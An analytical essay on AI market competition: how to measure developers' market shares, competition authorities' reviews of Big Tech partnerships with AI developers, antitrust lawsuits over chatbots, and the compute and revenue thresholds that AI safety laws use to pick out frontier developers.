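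The best open-weight models are now fairly close to the leaders, though still behind. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 92 points higher than Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, when experts graded their work on professional tasks. Under the usual rating formula, experts would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was smaller on every other test given to both models. The article also reports that open models typically cost about a third as much as comparable closed ones. The 2025 studies found a much larger discount, although they may have compared different models.

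To convert a gap in ratings into a capability lag in months, we would need to know when the leading developer first had a model as good as Kimi K3, on the same test and with the same graders. The lag would also vary by task. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in user votes and on research tasks, its lag is probably much longer in science than in conversation.

Some customers can't run a model even if its weights are open. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 graphics processors, according to NeuronFeed, so most customers would have to rent it from a host. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its records to outside companies could legally download the model but still be unable to use it.

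For a lot of work, customers don't want the best model. Demirer and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 by combining eight standard tests. In December 2025 the best models scored over 0.7, but half of OpenRouter's tokens went to models scoring about 0.44 or less, and 90 percent to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was highest for programming, at 0.51, followed by science, at 0.47. It was 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

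*State of AI* similarly finds that customers use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large amounts of less valuable work. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices now range over four orders of magnitude, and that a flagship model costs on average 31.5 times as much when it reasons at length. A company would pay that much to sort customer emails only if it valued quality very highly.

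However, the importance of a task does not reliably predict what customers pay. In the OpenRouter data, legal users paid an average of 16 cents per million input tokens, slightly less than the 17 cents paid for translation. The highest average, $1.40, was for making websites rank higher in search results. Perhaps the legal users were mostly searching through long documents, which a cheap model can do well. An authority would need to look at the actual jobs before treating legal work as a premium market.

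Defining markets by task would also make the industry look more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI for each use in 2025. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation was close to 8,000, while the figure for all uses together was much lower than most of these. They warn that their categories are not antitrust markets. The translation figure is still surprising, because many models translate well enough and one might have expected customers to spread among them. It may mean only that one cheap model was good value that year, and that customers would leave if that changed.

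### Four ways to measure a market share

Once an authority has chosen a market, it still has to measure each developer's share. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines turnover, token volume, downloads and web traffic as measures. Each leaves out important parts of the industry.

Turnover, or sales revenue, is the usual measure of market share in competition cases. It gives more weight to customers who pay more, which makes sense if they pay more because they value the product more. But it misses free use, and the revenue from an open-weight model often goes to someone other than its developer. If a company pays a host to run Llama, for example, the host receives the revenue and Meta may earn nothing.

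In principle, token volume includes free use. But it overstates the share of models that produce a lot of text, since a model that reasons for three pages before answering uses more tokens than one that answers directly. Each host can also count only its own traffic, and a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to report its use to anyone.

Download counts include models that people run themselves, but closed models have no downloads, so the counts can't be used to compare Claude with Llama. They also don't measure use, since one download may serve a million people and another may sit unused on a laptop.

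Web traffic is a reasonable guide to how many people visit chatbots, including free ones, but it misses API customers and assistants inside other products. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, estimated chatbot shares from website visits in July 2023. Because Microsoft had put its chatbot inside the Bing search engine, they had to guess its use from the growth in visits to bing.com since January.

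An authority can't add revenue, tokens, downloads and visits together, because they have no common unit. Adding them would also count some customers twice. Even for the same customers, shares of tokens and shares of revenue can be very different. Suppose closed models handle 30 percent of the tokens in a market and cost eight times as much per token as open ones. They would earn about 77 percent of the revenue. If they cost only three times as much, they would earn about 56 percent.

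Developers' shares also vary by measure in recent figures from Vercel, a company that hosts software. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports that DeepSeek handled 25.2 percent of the tokens between June and August 2026 and Anthropic 24.5 percent, but Anthropic and OpenAI received the great majority of spending on running models. OpenAI leads in the card data. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of American consumers paid for at least one of the four main services, and 2.4 percent paid OpenAI, or about five in six of the paying customers. Only 0.5 percent paid Anthropic.

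For open-weight models, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines Hugging Face downloads with the number of adapted versions and other measures. It finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since increased their lead.

| Measure | Data | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on running models | MindStudio, summer 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, together |
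| Paying consumers | Egan and colleagues, US, April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Tokens | MindStudio, on Vercel's traffic, June to August 2026 | DeepSeek, just ahead of Anthropic |
| Downloads and related measures, open-weight models only | Lambert and Brand, April 2026 | Chinese developers |
| Website visits | Vipra and Korinek, July 2023 | OpenAI |

The visit figures are old and mainly of historical interest. The others are all from 2026, and a lawyer could use them to present Anthropic as a leader, a close second or a small competitor of OpenAI.

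Thomas argues that when nobody can measure market shares properly, defining the market, calculating shares and judging market power become a single analysis. An authority would have to ask directly which developers restrain one another, and it would need much the same evidence to define the market as to judge power within it. For example, if customers would switch from Claude to DeepSeek if Claude's price rose, that is a reason both to put the two in one market and to think Anthropic's power is limited. Thomas wants more empirical research, especially customer surveys.

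This seems a sensible way to investigate, but it would leave companies with less certainty. Without market shares, for example, the American agencies could not use their presumptions against mergers.

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, goes further and doubts that good data would help much. Hovenkamp argues that shares of digital markets can change abruptly because many products are free and people can easily switch or use several at once, and cites the rapid growth of Grok and DeepSeek as one example. The OpenRouter data partly support this, because Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some time in 2025. But they also show that existing customers can stay with a provider while a newcomer grows, so a large share may still indicate power over customers who would find it hard to leave.

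### The predicted monopoly

In September 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, Vipra and Korinek predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several can. Training a leading model costs a lot but serving one more customer costs very little, so a developer's average cost falls as it grows. A single developer can also make several models for less than several developers would spend on one each. Newcomers would find it hard to catch up because skilled people, data and computing power were scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among developers behind the frontier.

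Fourteen months later, the same researchers described a very different industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 developers with models that users rated above OpenAI's original GPT-4, all within 20 months of its release in March 2023. Users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 times in 100. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached third place 17 months after it was founded, which suggested that a newcomer with enough money could still reach the frontier.

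The figure of 16 is weaker evidence against the prediction than it might seem. The original GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier by November 2024, and its rating was 154 points below that of OpenAI's latest model. Most of the developers that had passed it were competing behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek had expected many competitors. The close ratings of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic at the top are better evidence against a natural monopoly.

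Korinek and Vipra called these leading models close substitutes because users rated them so similarly. But similar ratings don't prove that customers would switch. A few months later, Claude's customers on OpenRouter mostly stayed with Claude even though a cheaper model with a better coding score was available. Ratings compare the models on average, but a particular customer may care about only one kind of work.

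At the end of 2026 there is still no monopoly at the frontier. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study by the European policy institute cep, concludes that competition between models is currently working. Behind the frontier, the prediction has been largely accurate. The number of developers with open-weight models on OpenRouter rose to 75 by December 2025, while the number with closed models had stayed at 10 since April. The lack of growth in closed-model developers could be an early sign that few companies can still afford to join the leaders, or newcomers may think open weights are the best way to attract customers.

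Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, and they warned that it could tip towards one company if a developer made a large breakthrough. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the structure of the market as unsettled and sets out four possible futures, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Models could become interchangeable, so that customers could easily switch between them, and still come from only a few very large companies, much as oil does.

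## What competition authorities and courts have decided about AI models

Competition authorities have had several chances to decide whether AI models compete closely enough to share a market. Between 2023 and 2025, the British and German authorities and the European Commission carried out nine reviews of five deals in which a large technology company invested in a developer of foundation models, hired its staff or formed a partnership with it. They blocked none of the deals. Eight of the reviews ended because officials decided that merger law did not cover the deal, so only one got as far as assessing competition.

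### When merger law applies

In the UK, the CMA can judge a deal's effect on competition only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation". Two businesses must have stopped being distinct. This can happen without an outright purchase if one gains material influence over the other, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. A later move from material influence to actual control can create a new relevant merger situation.

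The deal must also be big enough. In the 2024 reviews, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK, with the deal increasing their combined share. For a completed deal, the CMA normally has four months to act from when the deal closes or becomes public, whichever is later.

The 25 percent test is much looser than a market share test. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), officials can use any reasonable description of a product, whether or not it matches a relevant market, and can choose how to measure the share. A deal may therefore meet the test in a category that the CMA no longer uses once it starts to study competition.

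### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, an American developer with a chatbot called Pi. It also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive claims over the hiring. The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired a business, because the team brought its know-how and plans and could continue at Microsoft what it had been building. Microsoft had argued that it hadn't, since Inflection kept Pi, its users and the right to develop it further.

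Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the turnover test, so the CMA applied the 25 percent test to visits to chatbot websites. In February 2024, ChatGPT had 60 to 70 percent of UK visits, while Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had less than 5 percent each. The CMA reached 25 percent only by counting ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI.

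For the competition assessment, the CMA considered two worldwide markets, one for consumer chatbots and one for foundation models. It reasoned that a foundation model is not a substitute for a chatbot for ordinary consumers, because they would first have to fine-tune the model and add safeguards. It also thought that chatbots built for a particular company's needs were different from free chatbots that people use at work. It did not decide whether foundation models for consumers and for businesses belonged in separate markets.

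The CMA did not adopt either market definition, because it found that "no concerns arise on any plausible basis". It also did not base its analysis on a hypothetical monopolist test. In its guidelines, the CMA treats market definition as one tool among several and warns that products as varied as these often have no clear market boundary.

Microsoft chose the 14 chatbots covered by the share figures, on what it called a best-efforts basis. They included Gemini, Claude, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, but also Character.ai, which people mostly use to talk to invented characters, and Poe, which gives access to other companies' models. The list counted products that consumers could visit, so it cannot be read as a count of developers.

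The same figures might have triggered the American presumption against a merger. With ChatGPT alone at 60 percent or more, the HHI was at least 3,600, twice the level at which the presumption can apply. If Microsoft and OpenAI counted as one seller with 65 percent of the market, buying a chatbot with only 0.8 percent would raise the index by 104 points, enough to trigger the presumption. The CMA published Pi's share only as a range of 0 to 5 percent, so it may have been too small to do so.

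The CMA put little weight on the shares because they left out visits through apps and products were changing quickly. Still, they showed that Pi was small and not growing. It ranked tenth of the 14, far behind the ninth, while several rivals grew substantially in the first months of 2024.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In its internal documents, Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of other rivals but seldom mentioned Inflection. Many competitors knew little about the company. Inflection believed that Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart, but competitors said that other chatbots had this quality too, or that price, speed and accuracy mattered as much. Inflection had only begun to build a foundation model service for business customers. One potential customer said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer models with comparable personality, and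 another could not name anything that made Inflection stand out.

The CMA concluded in September 2024 that there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. This finding is more about Inflection than about the industry. Even in a market that one company dominates, an authority might allow the purchase of a weak rival, because it removes very little competition. The CMA also thought it unlikely that Inflection would have become a stronger rival later.

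According to the decision, when the CMA asked companies to list the top ten chatbots and the top ten model developers, the names that came up most often besides Microsoft and Inflection were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. One company named exactly those five as the leaders. The companies therefore had a much shorter list in mind than the table of 14 chatbots. Inflection was not on that shorter list, although the White House had included it among the seven AI companies that made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023.

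### Four partnerships outside British merger law

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral was the smallest of the partnerships. Microsoft invested €15 million in bonds convertible into less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares. Mistral agreed to rent some of Microsoft's computers and to offer its main commercial models on Azure. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, so it had no power to take the case further. Mistral got most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell its models through Amazon and others.

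The CMA explained that such a contract could give a cloud company material influence only if the developer depended on that company, for example because the contract required the developer to use only the company's computers or restricted how the developer could sell its own technology. This test concerns the relationship between two companies, so an official can apply it without knowing how many other developers there are.

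Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic met neither of the British tests for merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that officials tried several ways of describing and measuring what the two companies supplied, and none gave the companies a combined share of supply of 25 percent. The officials left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and they did not define a market.

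This outcome is only weak evidence about competition. It means the CMA couldn't find a category in which Amazon and Anthropic were jointly very large, but the deal would have fallen outside the law for the same reason if OpenAI had supplied 80 percent of every category and Amazon and Anthropic had shared the rest.

During the review, the CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the two could not possibly have 25 percent of foundation models because the CMA had identified "over 300 competitors". This figure is probably the CMA's count of known foundation models. If so, the association counted each model as a separate company, although many developers have several models. The association was right about the 25 percent test, but its figure is poor evidence of how many developers competed with Anthropic.

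Google's partnership with Anthropic raised the issue of competition between models more directly. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Gemini and Claude as "two of the leading FMs" (foundation models) and notes that both companies developed models, sold API access and offered chatbots. Google also supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold Claude through its Vertex platform.

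The CMA did not carry out a competition assessment because it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on the board. It had a right to be consulted on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights.

The CMA also considered whether the two companies might meet the 25 percent test because they offered two of the world's leading models, but it did not need to decide. By a simple count, two models would have been at least a quarter of any list of eight or fewer. This seems to be the closest that any competition authority came in these reviews to treating frontier models as a separate category, and it did so for a test that does not require a real market.

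The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Officials suspected that Microsoft had helped to secure his return and might now control OpenAI. When the review ended 15 months later, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had an exclusive licence to most of its technology and had long been its only supplier of computing power.

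The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It gave particular weight to changes in January 2025 that let OpenAI get more of its computing power elsewhere. Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA listed several markets where the partnership might harm competition, including cloud computing, office software, model development and chatbots, but assessed none of them. It added that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

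The CMA could have investigated the original investment in 2019, but its officials did not think it was worth doing then. The industry was young, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the legal deadline for investigating the investment had passed.

### Germany and Brussels

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had the same difficulty when it reviewed Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2023. According to LexBlog, it found that Microsoft had gained "material competitive influence", which is enough for a deal to count as a merger under German law but not under EU law. The size of the investment could bring the deal within German merger law only if OpenAI also had substantial activities in Germany, and the authority found that it had none before 2023.

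The Bundeskartellamt reached a similar result on Inflection in November 2024. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it agreed with the CMA that hiring a company's staff could amount to a merger, at least when combined with agreements on financing and technology. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the authority treated the staff and the agreements as Inflection's entire competitive potential, and so presumably looked at the whole company's turnover, which was too low to meet the turnover test. The deal was worth more than €400 million, enough for a separate test based on price, but that test also requires substantial operations in Germany, which Inflection did not have.

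The German authority seemed to think that Microsoft was worth watching in AI despite the competition it faced. Two months earlier, when it placed Microsoft under Germany's special rules for powerful digital companies, the Bundeskartellamt (2024) had said that Microsoft's leading position extended to artificial intelligence, partly because the company's strength in cloud computing allowed it to form partnerships with innovative developers such as OpenAI.

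The European Commission was even more worried about the Inflection deal, at least for a time. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), which reproduces the Commission's statement, the deal counted as a merger but fell below the EU's thresholds. Member states can ask the Commission to examine such a deal if it affects trade between them and threatens to affect competition significantly. In July 2024 the Commission thought the deal met all the conditions.

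The Commission never carried out the examination. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about cancer tests, that the Commission could not accept requests to examine a deal from countries whose own merger laws did not cover it. The countries that had requested this examination then withdrew their requests. The day after the ruling, the CMA found no realistic prospect of harm in the deal they had wanted examined. The CMA had done far more work on the facts by then, so its view deserves more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the end of the European case as a clearance.

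The Commission also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Commission officials saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership did not amount to a takeover.

| Deal | Authority | Market | Ground of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | UK, 2024 | Consumer chatbots and foundation models considered, neither settled | Inflection was a weak competitor |
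| Microsoft and Inflection | Germany, 2024 | None defined | Too little business in Germany |
| Microsoft and Inflection | EU, 2024 | None defined | Below the thresholds, and member states withdrew their requests |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Germany, 2023 | None defined | Too little business in Germany before 2023 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | EU, 2024 | None defined | Not a takeover |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | UK, 2025 | Several mentioned, none assessed | No recent change of control |
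| Microsoft and Mistral | UK, 2024 | None defined | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | None defined | Too small |
| Google and Anthropic | UK, 2024 | None defined | No material influence |

Only one of these nine outcomes, a decision about a minor chatbot, is evidence that authorities consider the field competitive. The investigations don't prove that the field is concentrated, because the CMA opens a case when it sees a reasonable chance of a problem, which is a low threshold.

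The eight outcomes on jurisdiction suggest that merger law is badly suited to catching early investments in AI developers. Its thresholds mostly depend on sales, and a laboratory may be worth billions before it sells anything. An authority could count the organisations able to make the next generation of products, as in Dow/DuPont, but only after establishing that it could review the deal.

Draft guidance in the UK may leave the CMA less freedom to experiment with categories when it applies the 25 percent share test. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update 2025 in review and outlook for 2026* says that the CMA would generally measure the share by criteria listed in the statute, such as value, quantity or workforce, and would have to describe the product in a way that matched its concern about competition. A test based on two of the world's leading models might still be possible if the concern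 was about research.

### The authorities' market studies

Authorities can study an industry without a deal to review, and these studies are better evidence of their views on competition than deal reviews are. In April 2024 the CMA reported that it had counted more than 330 models but also, more worryingly, more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Its first report on foundation models, in September 2023, was somewhat more optimistic, but it already warned that newcomers would need access to data and computing power.

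France's competition authority published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024. It named several independent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face, but was worried about their dependence on suppliers, especially on Nvidia for chips and for CUDA, the software programmers use to run models on those chips. It also warned about large technology companies' minority stakes in developers, which merger law often does not cover.

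In its June 2025 report, the Japan Fair Trade Commission divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. It describes Japanese developers entering with Japanese-language models, and considers how companies that control chips, data or widely used software might shut out rivals.

A market can therefore have many models and still raise concerns about concentration. If 50 developers all rent computers from the same three companies, counting the developers is little help in predicting what would happen if those companies raised their prices or favoured their own models. The CMA made a similar point about distribution. It noted in a footnote to its Mistral decision that platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock are still fairly new but could become a way to control how models reach customers.

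### Chatbots and the search market

American courts have dealt with generative AI mostly in cases about other subjects. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. By the time he decided on remedies in September 2025, chatbots had become a large part of the argument. He treated them as a new threat to Google's monopoly that might in time take users away from search. But he didn't put them in the same market as search engines, because people still used search engines for many things that chatbots didn't do.

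Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft, so he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. But he also banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini app, to stop Google from winning the chatbot market with the methods that had protected its search engine. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

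Judge Mehta's remedies ruling in the Google search case contains one of the more favourable official descriptions of competition among AI developers. He found that new companies had entered and that the lead in quality often passed from one developer to another. But he was deciding how to restore competition in search, so he did not have to define a market for generative AI or calculate anyone's share of it. A company accused of monopolising chatbots therefore could not cite the ruling as a decision that no such market exists.

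### Two lawsuits over generative AI

X Corp and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, made that accusation in August 2025, when they sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. They claimed that Apple and OpenAI were conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots, and that ChatGPT had at least 80 percent of the chatbot market. Judge Mark Pittman let the case go ahead in a brief order, described in LexisNexis' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the order does not establish that the chatbot market exists.

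The 80 percent figure is plausible for consumers, since OpenAI has a similar lead in the card payments that Egan and colleagues studied. It would be far too high for API access, where DeepSeek and Anthropic both have large shares of the traffic. The accusation therefore depends heavily on treating consumer chatbots separately from other ways of using models. The CMA made the same distinction when it reviewed Inflection, but did not commit to it.

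On September 14, 2026, X Corp and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Their case against OpenAI continued (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court refused to let OpenAI see them because they were not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). The settlement therefore did not decide whether chatbots form an antitrust market.

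In the second lawsuit, *Bryant v. Microsoft*, ChatGPT users claimed that Microsoft had held OpenAI back by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. They devoted about 13 pages of their complaint to arguing that a "Consumer Generative AI Market" is a distinct submarket, and only about one page to who competes in it, how concentrated it is and which countries it covers. The plaintiffs also argued that DeepSeek had lowered the barrier created by the cost of computing power but had not removed it.

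In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The judge also rejected Microsoft's bid to send the dispute to private arbitration. Antitrust claims can fail for many reasons, such as a weak link between the defendant's conduct and the plaintiffs' losses, so the dismissal does not by itself mean that the judge rejected the market the users had described.

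In another case, AI users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The alleged agreement includes Musk's AI business, which in a different court is accusing OpenAI of monopolising chatbots.

### AI assistants in WhatsApp

European authorities have come closest to using a market for AI assistants in a case about Meta's conduct. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for businesses that reach customers through WhatsApp. The terms barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant, so ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots would have to leave WhatsApp while Meta's own assistant stayed.

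Italy's competition authority widened an existing investigation into how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to temporarily suspend the new terms because they might limit access to the market for AI chatbot services. The European Commission opened its own case the same month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it was considering a similar temporary order. In March, Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee.

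The Commission provisionally considered Meta dominant in the market for consumer messaging apps, while the products that might suffer were AI assistants. Vestager and colleagues had warned that companies might extend their power into AI in this way. In such a case, an authority needs to show that WhatsApp is an important way to reach people, but not that the chatbot market is already concentrated. It can even act because the chatbot market is still competitive, in order to keep it that way.

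The EU also regulates large digital platforms through the Digital Markets Act, which avoids most arguments about markets. The Act lists kinds of service, and the Commission can impose duties on large companies that provide them. Virtual assistants are on the list, but as of September 2026 the Commission had not designated any (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

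### Broad markets and narrow ones

Companies under investigation usually argue for a broad market. Microsoft told the CMA that a market for chatbots would be artificial, because most generative AI products let users type messages without being chatbots, and assistants do many different jobs. On this view, a student who wants help with an essay could use ChatGPT, a writing tool or the assistant in a word processor, so these products compete with one another. If the market included all such products, ChatGPT's share would be much lower than its share of visits to chatbot websites.

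The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre that is usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues that authorities should be slow to assume that today's AI leaders can use their data to keep out competitors. It points out that OpenAI and other young companies took the lead in generative AI even though Google, Amazon and Meta had far more data about their users.

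This is a good argument against treating data as an unbeatable advantage, but it is weaker on the other things a developer needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both got billions of dollars and much of their computing power from the large cloud companies. Their success shows that a newcomer could reach the frontier with such a backer, but it is weaker evidence that one could do so alone.

There is also a case for defining several markets instead of a single broad or narrow one. A model developer can compete for consumers, programmers and companies that want API access, and may be strong with one group and weak with another. The CMA moved in this direction when it separated consumer chatbots from foundation models. Evidence on switching also supports separate markets, because consumers seem to change providers more readily than companies that build software on a model do.

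The argument for defining markets narrowly is that some customers, such as companies whose software depends on one model, can't easily use the alternatives, and a broad market would hide a developer's power over them. But a narrow definition needs evidence that these customers would stay after a price rise, and neither the CMA's web-visit figures nor the 80 percent share in the Texas complaint provides it. Almost nobody treated Pi as an alternative to ChatGPT, although both were in the same table of chatbots.

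## How safety rules pick out frontier developers

A safety regulator can usually decide whether a rule applies to a developer without knowing who its customers are or what alternatives they have. Existing and proposed rules pick out frontier developers by how much computing went into a model, how big the company is, what the model can do, or some combination of these. For the first two, an official mostly needs numbers from the developer's records. Testing what a model can do takes much more work, though it comes closer to what the official wants to know.

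American rules mostly leave out hosts and sellers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, put duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. In the earlier example of a legal drafting tool that ran on Claude, only Anthropic could have owed duties for the model under the two newer laws, not the software company or Amazon, which hosted the model.

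### Estimating training compute

Most legal definitions start from training compute. For a language model of the usual design, there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. When a token passes through the model, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per weight per token.

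The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the European threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

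Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so N includes only those weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of even the European threshold, yet the model performed about as well as GPT-4o.

The formula covers pretraining, but the legal total may include more. SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in full, includes the computing used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a developer used a model the size of the largest Llama 3 to generate 10 trillion tokens of practice answers, then trained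 the model on all of them. Generating takes about two operations per weight per token and training takes six, so this stage would add 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and nearly double the total.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to cross the threshold. A company that used a tiny amount of computing to adapt another developer's very large open-weight model would therefore probably not count as a frontier developer, even if the model counted as a frontier model. The definition includes a developer that has only begun training, so a company can fall under the law before it has a finished model.

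### The compute thresholds in law

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023. It was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed criteria. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time and that the number has no strong technical basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then legislators had begun to copy the 10^26 threshold.

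Under California's SB 53, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took over 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar threshold but also required the computing to have cost at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and substituted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, use the same definition.

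The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable or influential. SB 53's definition, by contrast, excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it is.

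Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the rebuttal should get easier for an older model as the leading models improve. The Commission can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

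### Revenue and users

SB 53 also sorts frontier developers by size. Any frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

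An early version of the bill set this figure at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the increase among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Other changes removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and ended the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. The revenue figure thus came from a political bargain over which companies could handle the paperwork, so there is little reason to expect it to reflect how much danger a developer poses.

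The definition counts revenue of every kind. If a car maker with sales of $50 billion owned a laboratory that trained a frontier model, the laboratory would count as large from the start, even if it had never sold anything. An independent laboratory with the same model and $5 billion from investors would not count as large until the year after its sales passed $500 million. Merger law had a similar problem with OpenAI, whose business in Germany was too small for a review when Microsoft first invested. The word "affiliate" normally refers to companies under common control, and control is a familiar question in competition law. The revenue of an investor with influence but no control, which is how the CMA described Microsoft's position at OpenAI, would probably not be added to the developer's.

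The AI Act instead makes commercial reach part of the Commission's decision to designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. Most are technical, such as the number of parameters, the size of the data set and benchmark results, but one is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another criterion is the number of registered end users. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's platform law, also has a threshold of 10,000 business users.

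| Rule | Training compute | Commercial size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can rebut | 10,000 business users, as one criterion for designation |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California |
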